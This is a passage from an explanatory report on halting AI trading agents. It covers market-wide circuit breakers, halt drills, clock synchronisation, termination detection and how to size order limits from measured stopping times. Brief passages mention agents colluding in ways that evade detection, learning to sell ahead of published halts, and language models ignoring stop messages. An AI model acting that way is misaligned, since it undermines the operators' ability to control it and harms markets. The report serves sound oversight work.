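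News coverage made the proposal sound more definite than it was in Breeden's speech. Seers (2026) listed market-wide kill switches among measures "under consideration", and AGCC, a Scottish chamber of commerce, told its members that Breeden had "called for" one. In the speech, Breeden neither announced a decision to build such a switch nor recommended building one.

In September, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reported a firmer position from Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor. But an AI kill switch might control only one model or one firm, so it would not necessarily halt a market.

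Breeden also said that relying on "a human in the loop for all agent actions" was unlikely to be realistic. That remark is about approving every trade or payment, which would remove most of an agent's speed. A person can still be responsible for stopping an agent without approving each action, but the alerts that nobody acted on at Citigroup show that this arrangement is weak too.

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), warned in November 2026 that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). He had made a similar argument in a 2024 speech, including the risk that agents could collude in ways that evade detection (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). In October 2025 he told members of parliament that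 the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

A price-triggered halt can address only some of these dangers. It could interrupt a sudden sell-off and give buyers time to return, but it would do little about collusion, because agents that keep prices a little too high don't produce the sharp move that triggers a halt.

The FPC returned to the subject in its November assessment of financial stability. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee considered the use of AI agents in systemically important functions still limited, and wanted safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. The committee also concluded that agents could worsen a market shock even if each one was pursuing its intended objective. Firms would then have no faulty agent to stop and no reason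 to use their own kill switches, which makes this case a better argument for a market-wide control than the faulty models in Breeden's example.

### Are autonomous traders too far off to plan for?

Many traders doubt that agentic trading is close. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, found that they expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. In The TRADE's *Automation cannot replace human traders, experts stress*, Matthew Cheung, chief executive of the software company ipushpull, likewise said that fully autonomous agents would not arrive in financial markets "for quite a long time".

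A survey of financial firms by the Bank and the FCA, published in October 2026, partly supports them. Business Quarter gives these results for firms that completed the full survey.

| What the firm's agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

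The survey covers financial services in general, so an agent in the table may only answer customers' questions and never trade. Even so, an agent doesn't need broad autonomy to trade in error. The algorithm that sold 75,000 E-minis had one narrow task and followed its instructions exactly.

Traders also have an interest in the answer, and some of their managers see it differently. According to *AI could shrink trader roles*, one manager was already wondering whether to replace ten traders with eight agents, plus an AI engineer and a risk manager to supervise them. Retail customers already trade through language-model agents, although most of their accounts are probably too small to move a market.

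The traders' view is a good reason not to rush a special halt for AI agents, but a weaker reason not to study one, because the simulations cost little and a badly designed halt can do harm.

### Selling before the halt, or somewhere else

If traders can see a halt coming, some will sell early to avoid being stuck with their shares, and the selling brings the halt closer. In January 2016, China's exchanges introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes if an index of large companies fell 5 percent, and closed the market for the day if it fell 7 percent. On 7 January the index fell 5 percent within 15 minutes of opening. After the pause, the loss passed 7 percent within minutes, and regulators suspended the circuit breaker that day. The market had been falling for other reasons too, so it is uncertain how much the circuit breaker contributed.

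One response is to put the thresholds further apart. In the US, the first halt comes after a 7 percent fall and the second at 13 percent, so a market that has just reopened after the first is not close to a second halt. Velocity Logic may also be harder to anticipate, because it measures movement over a short period and gives traders no fixed price to watch. But an agent that knows the published rules could learn to sell ahead of either kind of halt, and many agents built on the same model could learn this at the same time. A simulation could test for this before an exchange adopts a rule.

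Traders can also move to another exchange when one slows trading. In 2010 the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a stock when its price moved too fast, so that more orders could arrive. Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash* argues that this might work if all trading took place on one exchange, but US share trading had spread across many. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, said that the exchanges' differing rules had made the disruption worse.

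The common rule of June 2010 resolved that objection for US shares, but it is harder to resolve for an agent that can trade in several countries or on crypto exchanges, which have no common halt. When one market halts, such an agent may sell something similar in another. A halt also leaves firms with unfinished hedges, as a kill switch does, but it affects all of them at once.

### Which orders come from AI?

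A halt that applied only to AI agents would leave other traders free to buy, but the exchange would have to know which orders to block. Business Quarter reports that financial institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. EU rules already require a trading firm to know which algorithm is responsible for each of its orders, but the exchange can't tell from this whether a language model was involved.

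It is also unclear what an AI label should mean. In AllPath, language models can change the trading strategies overnight, but ordinary software sends the orders. A person may approve a trade that an agent has chosen, or start a conventional algorithm on an agent's advice. A firm that wanted its orders to get through a halt could have a person or a simple program carry out the last step. The label would then be accurate, but it wouldn't help the halt stop trades that an agent had chosen.

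Ordinary circuit breakers stop everyone, so they don't need to identify which traders are AI agents and can't miss one that is mislabeled. They are more disruptive than a halt for agents alone, because they also stop people who might have bought. Labels would be more useful afterwards, when investigators want to know whether agents started a fall in prices or joined one already under way.

### Which stages a market-wide halt shortens

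The effect on a single faulty agent differs from stage to stage.

| Stage | With a market-wide halt |
|---|---|
| Detection | Faster if the agent moves prices enough to trigger the rule, but otherwise unchanged |
| Escalation | The exchange stops trading without waiting for anyone, but the firm still has to find the agent and decide to stop it |
| Propagation | Very short on the halted exchange, unchanged elsewhere |
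| Drain | Resting orders can't fill during the halt, but may fill after it |
| Confirmation | Unchanged |

Prices do not reliably reveal one firm's mistakes. The NYSE found that only six of the stocks Knight traded in error had prices extreme enough to justify canceling trades. A firm may therefore build up a large unwanted position without triggering a halt, particularly if it spreads its orders over many stocks.

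When a halt does trigger, it mainly gives the firm time to cancel its orders. At Citigroup's average rate of $1.7 million a second, a five-second pause on every exchange would have postponed about $8 million of sales, and a five-minute pause about $500 million. The algorithm would have resumed selling after either pause unless someone had canceled the orders first. Citigroup's trader took two and a half to three and a half minutes to cancel them after noticing the problem, so a five-minute pause would have been long enough only if the trader had noticed within about the first 90 to 150 seconds.

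Language-model agents may need longer pauses than the algorithms of 2010. TradingAgents takes more than 240 seconds to make a decision, so a five-second pause could begin and end while it was still analysing prices from before the fall. It might then send an order based on those prices into a market that had just reopened. A ten-minute freeze, like the one Wang and Saxena simulated, would leave time for two complete decisions. It would also stop everyone else, including conventional algorithms that don't need the extra time.

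## How to run and time a halt drill

Firms seldom know their halt latency because no single record contains it. A stop control's log often starts when the command reaches a server and ends when a setting changes. The exchange records the time of the last fill, but nobody has much reason to compare the two records until something goes wrong. Each team may also time only its own part of the halt, as the drone study did with its server's checks.

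A firm could measure the total latency by stopping a live agent, but Pan writes that most teams avoid this because the drill might cause an incident. A market maker also loses its trading during the drill, and the result goes out of date. Kelly, in *AI Agent Kill Switches*, a post for a company that sells agent controls, points out that normal operation never exercises a kill switch. An update to the login system can therefore break the switch without producing an error that anyone reads.

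Regular testing appears to be rare. In a 2026 poll of more than 3,400 people by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, only 12 percent said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly (*The AI Security Gap*). Another 39 percent did not know whether their organisation had such a process (*Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*).

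ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* reports that 56 percent of respondents did not know how long they would need to halt an AI system after a security incident, while 32 percent believed they could do it within 60 minutes. An agent trading $5,000 a second in error would trade $18 million in that hour.

Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026) surveyed 459 security, compliance and technology professionals. Among organisations with AI in production, 23 percent had never tested whether they could terminate an agent ("end to end", according to *AI Governance Gap Continues Growing*, a Kiteworks post on the same survey). The other 77 percent may include organisations that tested once and never again. Kiteworks sells data-security products, and only 16 percent of its respondents worked in financial services. Trading firms may do better,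 since EU and UK rules require them to test the kill function yearly, though the rules don't require them to time it.

### The steps of a drill

The drill below times the whole sequence, from a fault the testers cause to the last effect of that fault. For example, the testers make an agent buy one share per second of a company that isn't on its approved list.

1. Define "stopped" in writing. The firm might require that no order is open at any exchange or broker, that no payment is pending and that the agent's credentials no longer work. List every route the agent can use.
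2. Limit the possible damage. Put a low cap on the agent's total trading at the gateway, and give one observer a separate way to stop it. In a live market, use only orders the firm is willing to have filled, because regulators may treat orders that a firm plans to cancel as manipulation.
3. Tell as few people as possible. The head of risk, the compliance officer and the observer need to know. The monitoring desk and the people who can order a halt should not, because staff who expect a drill will respond unusually fast.
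4. Start the fault and record the time of the first wrong order (t0). Then wait for staff to find it.
5. Record the alert (t1), the halt command (t2) and the moment each route closes (t3).
6. Take the time of the last fill or payment (t4) from the exchange's or payment network's records.
7. Search for stragglers, which are actions that take effect after the halt appears complete.
8. Lift the block while the agent is still switched off, and check whether anything goes out. Some software stores refused orders and tries them again later.

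The drill should follow the orders through every system, unlike Citigroup's tests, which covered one system at a time. Testers may also be tempted to replace each time point with one that would make the halt look faster or more complete than it was.

| Point | What to record | Tempting substitute |
|---|---|---|
| t0 | The first wrong order | The first alert |
| t1 | The alert in the monitoring log, and separately when someone first reads it | Only the time someone reads it |
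| t2 | The moment the person gives the command | When the server receives it |
| t3 | When the last open route starts refusing all new orders | The first refusal on any route |
| t4 | The last fill in the exchange's records | The last order in the agent's own log |
| t5 | When every order has a confirmed final status | When the agent goes quiet |

If the agent sends one order a second, the records can place t3 only to within a second. A separate program can measure it more precisely by sending small test requests on each route several times a second. The program should keep sending them for some time after the first refusal, because another server may still accept requests, as Leon found with deleted Google keys.

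Small test orders make detection hard to measure. An agent that buys one $50 share a second will not trigger an alert set at $2 million. The testers can lower the alert threshold for the drill, but then they aren't testing the real one. They can also run the fault at full size in a test environment, where no money is at risk, but staff may notice that the orders aren't real. A firm may need both a full-size drill in a test environment to check the alerts and a small live drill to time the people and the live connections.

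Kelly describes a kill as four separate operations, which are a useful guide to finding stragglers. The firm has to stop the running program, revoke its credentials, deal with actions already sent, and stop any other agents it started. For each operation, someone should check for activity after t5. The checks have to continue for longer than the slowest timer in the system, which could be two minutes for CME's cancel-on-disconnect or more than 20 minutes for a credential like Google's. If a good-till order remains in a closed market, they may have to continue into the next session, because the order may not fill until then.

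A firm with several stop controls has to time each one. In the *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* experiments, the language model could request an emergency stop, but this took at least one model turn, and cutting the motors took two. A safety pilot also had a radio switch that acted directly on the autopilot, and the team tried it in flight. A drill for trading agents should likewise time the block at the gateway, since some language models ignore a message telling them to stop.

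Pan recommends writing each control's measured time in the emergency instructions, along with what to do if the control takes longer than that. Operators need this time to know when to stop waiting. For example, the instructions might state that a pause normally takes 45 seconds and that, if the agent is still sending requests after 60 seconds, the operator should switch to another control.

### Getting the clocks to agree

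The firm's computer records the halt command and the exchange's computer records the last fill, so an error in either clock changes the measured latency. In the earlier example of a race between a fill and a cancel, the halt latency was 312 milliseconds. If the firm's clock had been 400 milliseconds fast, the last fill would have appeared to come 88 milliseconds before the command.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2025) already requires trading firms and venues to synchronise the clocks they use for reportable events with Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the international time standard. These rules have applied since 2 March 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ*. The accuracy limits are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission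 Delegated Regulation* (2025).

| Clock | Largest permitted difference from UTC |
|---|---|
| Firm using high-frequency algorithmic trading | 100 microseconds |
| Firm trading by voice or negotiation, or where a person has to answer a request for a price | 1 second |
| Venue that takes more than 1 millisecond to process and acknowledge a message | 1 millisecond |
| Venue that takes 1 millisecond or less | 100 microseconds |

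The largest possible error in a measured interval is the sum of the two clocks' errors. For a high-frequency firm on the slower kind of venue, this is 1.1 milliseconds, which hardly matters in a halt that takes 312 milliseconds. If a clock is allowed to be off by a full second, the error could exceed the time CME needs to block new orders. The annexes give no separate limit for slower algorithmic trading, which would include many language-model agents.

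Pressing a pause button is probably not a reportable event, so the command may be timed by an ordinary office computer that these limits don't cover. The testers should compare every clock with the same reference before and after the drill and correct for the differences.

They also need to know where each system applies its timestamps. One program may stamp an order when it creates the message, and another when the message leaves the firm's network. The regulation requires firms to identify the exact point, show that it stays the same and review the arrangement at least once a year.

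A simpler method is to record both the command and the arrival of the last fill report on one computer. This adds the report's travel time to the measured latency but avoids errors from a mismatch between two clocks. If the agent takes four minutes to decide, either method is accurate enough.

### How to know that everything has stopped

An agent that has gone quiet may still be waiting for a message. Computer scientists study this problem as termination detection. *A Fault-Tolerant Version of Safra's Termination Detection Algorithm* (Fokkink, Karlos and Tatman, 2026) treats a network as terminated only when every program in it is passive and no messages are in transit between them.

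Suppose a firm runs a research agent, a strategy agent and an order agent. The strategy agent tells the order agent to buy 500 shares and then goes idle. An operator who checks while the message is still in a queue finds all three agents idle. The order agent then reads the message and buys the shares.

Safra's algorithm detects messages that are still on their way by counting them. Each agent records how many messages it has sent minus how many it has received. A supervising program passes a token (a small message that carries a running total) from agent to agent in a fixed circle. Each agent waits until it is idle, adds its count to the total and passes the token on. Here the strategy agent adds 1 and the others add 0, so the total is 1, which means a message is still on its way.

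A total of zero can still be wrong, because the agents may exchange messages while the token is moving.

| Step | What happens | Total on the token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The token visits the research agent, which is idle | 0 |
| 2 | The strategy agent asks the research agent for a new analysis and goes idle | 0 |
| 3 | The research agent wakes, tells the order agent to buy, and keeps working | 0 |
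| 4 | The order agent receives the message, buys, and goes idle | 0 |
| 5 | The token visits the strategy agent, which has sent one message | 1 |
| 6 | The token visits the order agent, which has received one message | 0 |

Every agent was idle when the token visited it and the total is zero, but the research agent is still working and could request another purchase. Safra's algorithm keeps the supervisor from reporting too early that everything has stopped by having each agent mark itself when it receives a message. A marked agent marks the token, and the supervisor then sends the token round again regardless of the total. In the example, the order agent's mark forces a second round. The supervisor reports that everything has stopped only after a round with a total of zero and no marks.

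When agents repeatedly hand subtasks to other agents, the method in Dijkstra and Scholten's *Termination detection for diffusing computations* may fit better. It lets the agent that started the work detect when all of it has finished. In outline, each agent reports back to the one that gave it work only after it is idle and has heard back from every agent it gave work to. The first agent can then wait for reports from only the agents it gave work to, without knowing how many others joined in. The method requires an acknowledgement for every message.

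Neither method covers an exchange, which won't carry a firm's token. But if the firm first blocks new orders on every route, the agents can keep sending each other messages without trading, and the firm needs to track only the orders that left the gateway before the block. It counts these orders and subtracts those that the exchange has reported as completely filled, cancelled, rejected or expired. If 140 orders left and 138 have a final status, two could still trade. The number of orders that could still trade can only fall after the block, and the halt is complete when it reaches zero.

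The firm should check this count against the exchange's own list of open orders, because its own records may be wrong, as AllPath's were.

Killing an agent can erase its message count. Fokkink and colleagues solve this by keeping a separate count for each program, so that the others can discard the messages they exchanged with a dead one. This works only because the surviving programs ignore any message that arrives from a program they know has crashed, but an exchange does not ignore a dead agent's orders. The method also needs a way to detect every crash without ever treating a slow program as dead. These algorithms are easy to get wrong. An automated check found a subtle bug in an earlier published version of this one.

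It is even harder to confirm that software has halted if it restarts by itself. Freiling, Majuntke and Mittal, in *On Detecting Termination in the Crash-Recovery Model*, proved that termination detection is impossible when programs may crash and recover and messages can take any length of time to arrive. A weaker version is possible under certain conditions if the detector may make a limited number of mistakes, but an operator can't tell whether the current answer is one of them. Many firms run their software on platforms that restart failed programs automatically, and they should switch this feature off before they confirm a halt.

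### What each second costs

The times from a drill show which stage is worth shortening. Suppose an agent trades $100,000 a second in error. Detection takes 4 seconds, escalation 90 seconds and propagation 0.8 seconds, and waiting orders worth $300,000 fill after the block:

X = $100,000 × (4 + 90 + 0.8) + $300,000  
X = $9,780,000

If an automatic rule cuts escalation to one second, the exposure falls to $880,000.

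| Source of exposure | A person decides | An automatic rule decides |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Escalation | $9,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Propagation | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Orders that fill after the block | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Total | $9,780,000 | $880,000 |

Halving propagation instead would save $40,000, about 0.4 percent of the original exposure. A firm that timed only what happens after the command might spend its money on propagation, because it would not have measured the 90 seconds of escalation. Once the automatic rule is in place, detection is the largest item, followed by the waiting orders, so further work on escalation would save little.

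### Setting an order limit from a measured stopping time

Factory engineers have a standard way to turn a stopping time into a safety margin. A press can't stop instantly, so its designers place a light curtain in front of it, a set of beams that triggers a stop when a hand breaks one. The curtain has to be far enough away that the press becomes harmless before the hand reaches it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2019), which adopts the 2010 edition of the international standard ISO 13855 unchanged, gives the distance as:

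S = (K × T) + C

S is the minimum distance and K is the speed of the approaching hand or body. T is the time from when the curtain detects the hand until the machine can no longer hurt anyone. C is how far the hand can pass the curtain before the curtain detects it. In one of the standard's examples, the curtain takes 30 milliseconds to react and the machine 250 to stop, so T is 0.28 seconds. With a speed of 1,600 millimetres a second and 128 millimetres for C, the distance is:

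1,600 × 0.28 + 128 = 576 millimetres

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) replaced the 2010 edition. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the safety equipment maker Pilz, gives the new formula as S = (K × T) + DDS + Z. The core is still K × T, speed multiplied by stopping time. DDS allows for reaching past the safeguard, and Z covers such things as measurement error and weakening brakes.

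For a trading agent, the distance becomes an amount of money.

| Symbol | At a machine | For a trading agent |
|---|---|---|
| S | Distance between the curtain and the danger | Gap between the order limit and the most the firm can accept |
| K | Speed of the hand | Highest rate at which the agent could trade in error |
| T | Time from detection until the machine is safe | Time from crossing the limit until the block on new orders |
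| C | How far the hand gets before detection | Value of waiting orders that fill after the block |

C carries over only loosely, since it covers movement before detection at the machine but fills after the block in trading. Still, both are fixed amounts that the firm has to add, however fast the stop is.

Suppose the firm can accept at most $5 million of erroneous trades, and the times in the worked example run from the moment the agent crosses its limit. With the automatic rule, the agent could trade another $880,000, so the firm should set the limit no higher than $4.12 million. If a person decides whether to halt, the agent could trade another $9.78 million, which is over $5 million however low the limit is. The firm would have to shorten the halt or use its gateway to cap the agent's trading at about $49,500 a second.

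K should be the highest rate that the gateway allows, even if the agent normally trades far less. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855 lets designers use a machine's normal speed, because someone is unlikely to reach in at the same moment that the machine runs too fast. In trading, however, the fault that makes the halt necessary may also make the agent trade faster, as happened when Knight's repair spread the problem to all eight servers.

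The 2010 standard recommends measuring T at least ten times, with the stop signal sent at the moment that produces the longest stopping time. This advice applies almost directly to a halt drill. That moment is just after a check for an agent that checks for a pause only at the start of each decision, and just after a refresh for a system that keeps a copy of its permissions.

The engineer then uses the longest measured time or the average plus three standard deviations (a measure of how widely the results vary), whichever is greater. According to Pilz, the 2024 edition uses the highest of ten measurements. The older text warns against using the average alone, because about half of all stops would take longer. It also advises against discarding an unusually slow result unless it is safe to assume that the measurement was wrong. In a halt drill, a full message queue may have delayed the command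 in the slow run.

The written record should state who made the measurements, what equipment they used, how they chose the worst case and how they defined the safe condition. The standard also recommends regular checks if ageing parts may lengthen a machine's stopping time. Software doesn't wear out, but other teams keep changing it, which can also lengthen its stopping time. Pan recommends a drill every quarter and gives the example of a switch that took 12 seconds in one quarter and 47 in the next.

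### How many drills are enough?

The average plus three standard deviations covers nearly all results if they cluster evenly around the average. Halt times often don't, because most halts finish quickly and a few get stuck. Suppose a firm runs 20 drills. Seventeen finish in 2 seconds, one takes 40 seconds, and two are still incomplete when the testers give up after ten minutes. The average of the 18 completed halts is about 4 seconds, which is twice as long as most of them took and leaves out the two slowest halts.

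Percentiles describe the results better. The 90th percentile is 40 seconds, meaning that 90 percent of halts finished within that time. The 95th percentile falls among the halts that never finished, so the firm can report only that it is more than 600 seconds. A useful report would give the median of 2 seconds, the 90th percentile of 40 seconds, and the fact that 2 of the 20 halts never finished.

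A drill should not count if the agent had already finished its orders when the stop command arrived, because it doesn't measure how quickly the command works. Lee, Kim and Park's *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), a test of whether outside signals can halt a malicious web agent, corrects for a similar problem by excluding agents that refuse the malicious task before they reach the stop signal. For example, if 40 of 100 agents refuse early and the signal stops 45 of the other 60, its success rate is 75 percent, not 45 percent.

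Even a perfect series of drills proves less than it seems to. Suppose a firm wants to show that at least 95 percent of its halts finish within 10 seconds. If exactly 95 percent did, the chance that n independent drills would all meet the limit would be 0.95ⁿ. For ten drills, that is about 60 percent, so ten good results would be unsurprising even if one halt in 20 overran. The firm needs enough drills to bring this chance below 5 percent:

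0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.051  
0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

The firm needs 59 drills without an overrun to have 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of halts meet the limit. If the plan allows for one overrun, the firm needs 93 drills. To have the same confidence for at least 99 percent of halts, it needs 299 drills without an overrun.

At one drill a quarter, 59 drills would take almost 15 years, and the system would have changed many times by then. It is more practical to split the drill and have a program test propagation and drain automatically, once each trading day at a random time, which would produce 59 results in about 12 weeks. These results are suitable for estimating percentiles. They should be kept separate from the results of drills run at the worst moment, which are suitable for setting an order limit.

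Pressing the button 59 times on one quiet afternoon would not give 59 independent results, because every press would come under the same traffic and much the same system state. Escalation drills can't give 59 independent results either, because staff learn from each surprise. A few escalation drills a year on different shifts, including one when the usual desk is on leave, would reveal more than a precise percentile.

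### The price of automatic halts

An automatic rule removes most of the exposure in the worked example, but it will sometimes stop an agent that is working properly. Halt latency doesn't measure these false stops, so a rule that halted every agent immediately would score very well despite being useless. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* therefore also runs each stop signal on 250 harmless tasks, and counts a signal as selective only if it stops malicious agents and lets harmless ones finish. A halt drill also needs to measure how often the rule stops agents that are working properly.

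False halts can cost more than the automatic rule saves, because real faults are rare and the rule checks constantly. In the worked example, the rule cuts exposure by $8.9 million per fault. If the firm loses 3.4 percent of the value it trades in error, as Citigroup did, that saves about $300,000. If the agent has one such fault a year and a false halt costs $5,000 in missed trades and staff time, about 60 false halts a year would cancel the saving. A rule that checks once a minute during US stock-market hours makes about 98,000 checks a year.

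| Share of checks that wrongly trigger a halt | False halts a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 98 | About $490,000 |
| 0.01% | About 10 | About $49,000 |

In this example, a rule that is right 99.9 percent of the time would therefore lose money, but one that is right 99.99 percent of the time would be well worth having. The result depends on the assumed costs. A firm that could be bankrupted by a single fault, as Knight nearly was, might reasonably accept the 99.9 percent rule.

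A firm can test a halt rule before letting it stop anything, either by running it on past trading days or by recording when it would have halted a live agent. If the rule triggers too often, the firm can require two warning signs together, such as an unusual position and an unusual trading rate. Suppose each sign catches 90 percent of faults, gives a false warning in 0.1 percent of checks and is independent of the other. Requiring both would cause about one false halt in ten years but catch only 81 percent of faults. In practice the signs would probably not be fully independent, since both may depend on the same market data.

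The firm can also make each false halt less disruptive by blocking one agent's new orders instead of stopping the whole firm. The block should stay on until a person has reviewed the halt. But people who lift several false halts a day may stop checking carefully, as Citigroup's traders had become used to pop-up warnings.

One benefit of false halts is that they exercise the stop control under real conditions. Kelly makes a similar point about stops that trigger when an agent misses a regular signal: they run all the time, and someone notices immediately when they fail by stopping a healthy agent. A firm that records t2, t3 and t4 for every false halt gets measurements that would otherwise require a drill. Many will come from volatile markets, when message queues are long, so they may predict halt latency in the next emergency better than a drill on a quiet morning would.
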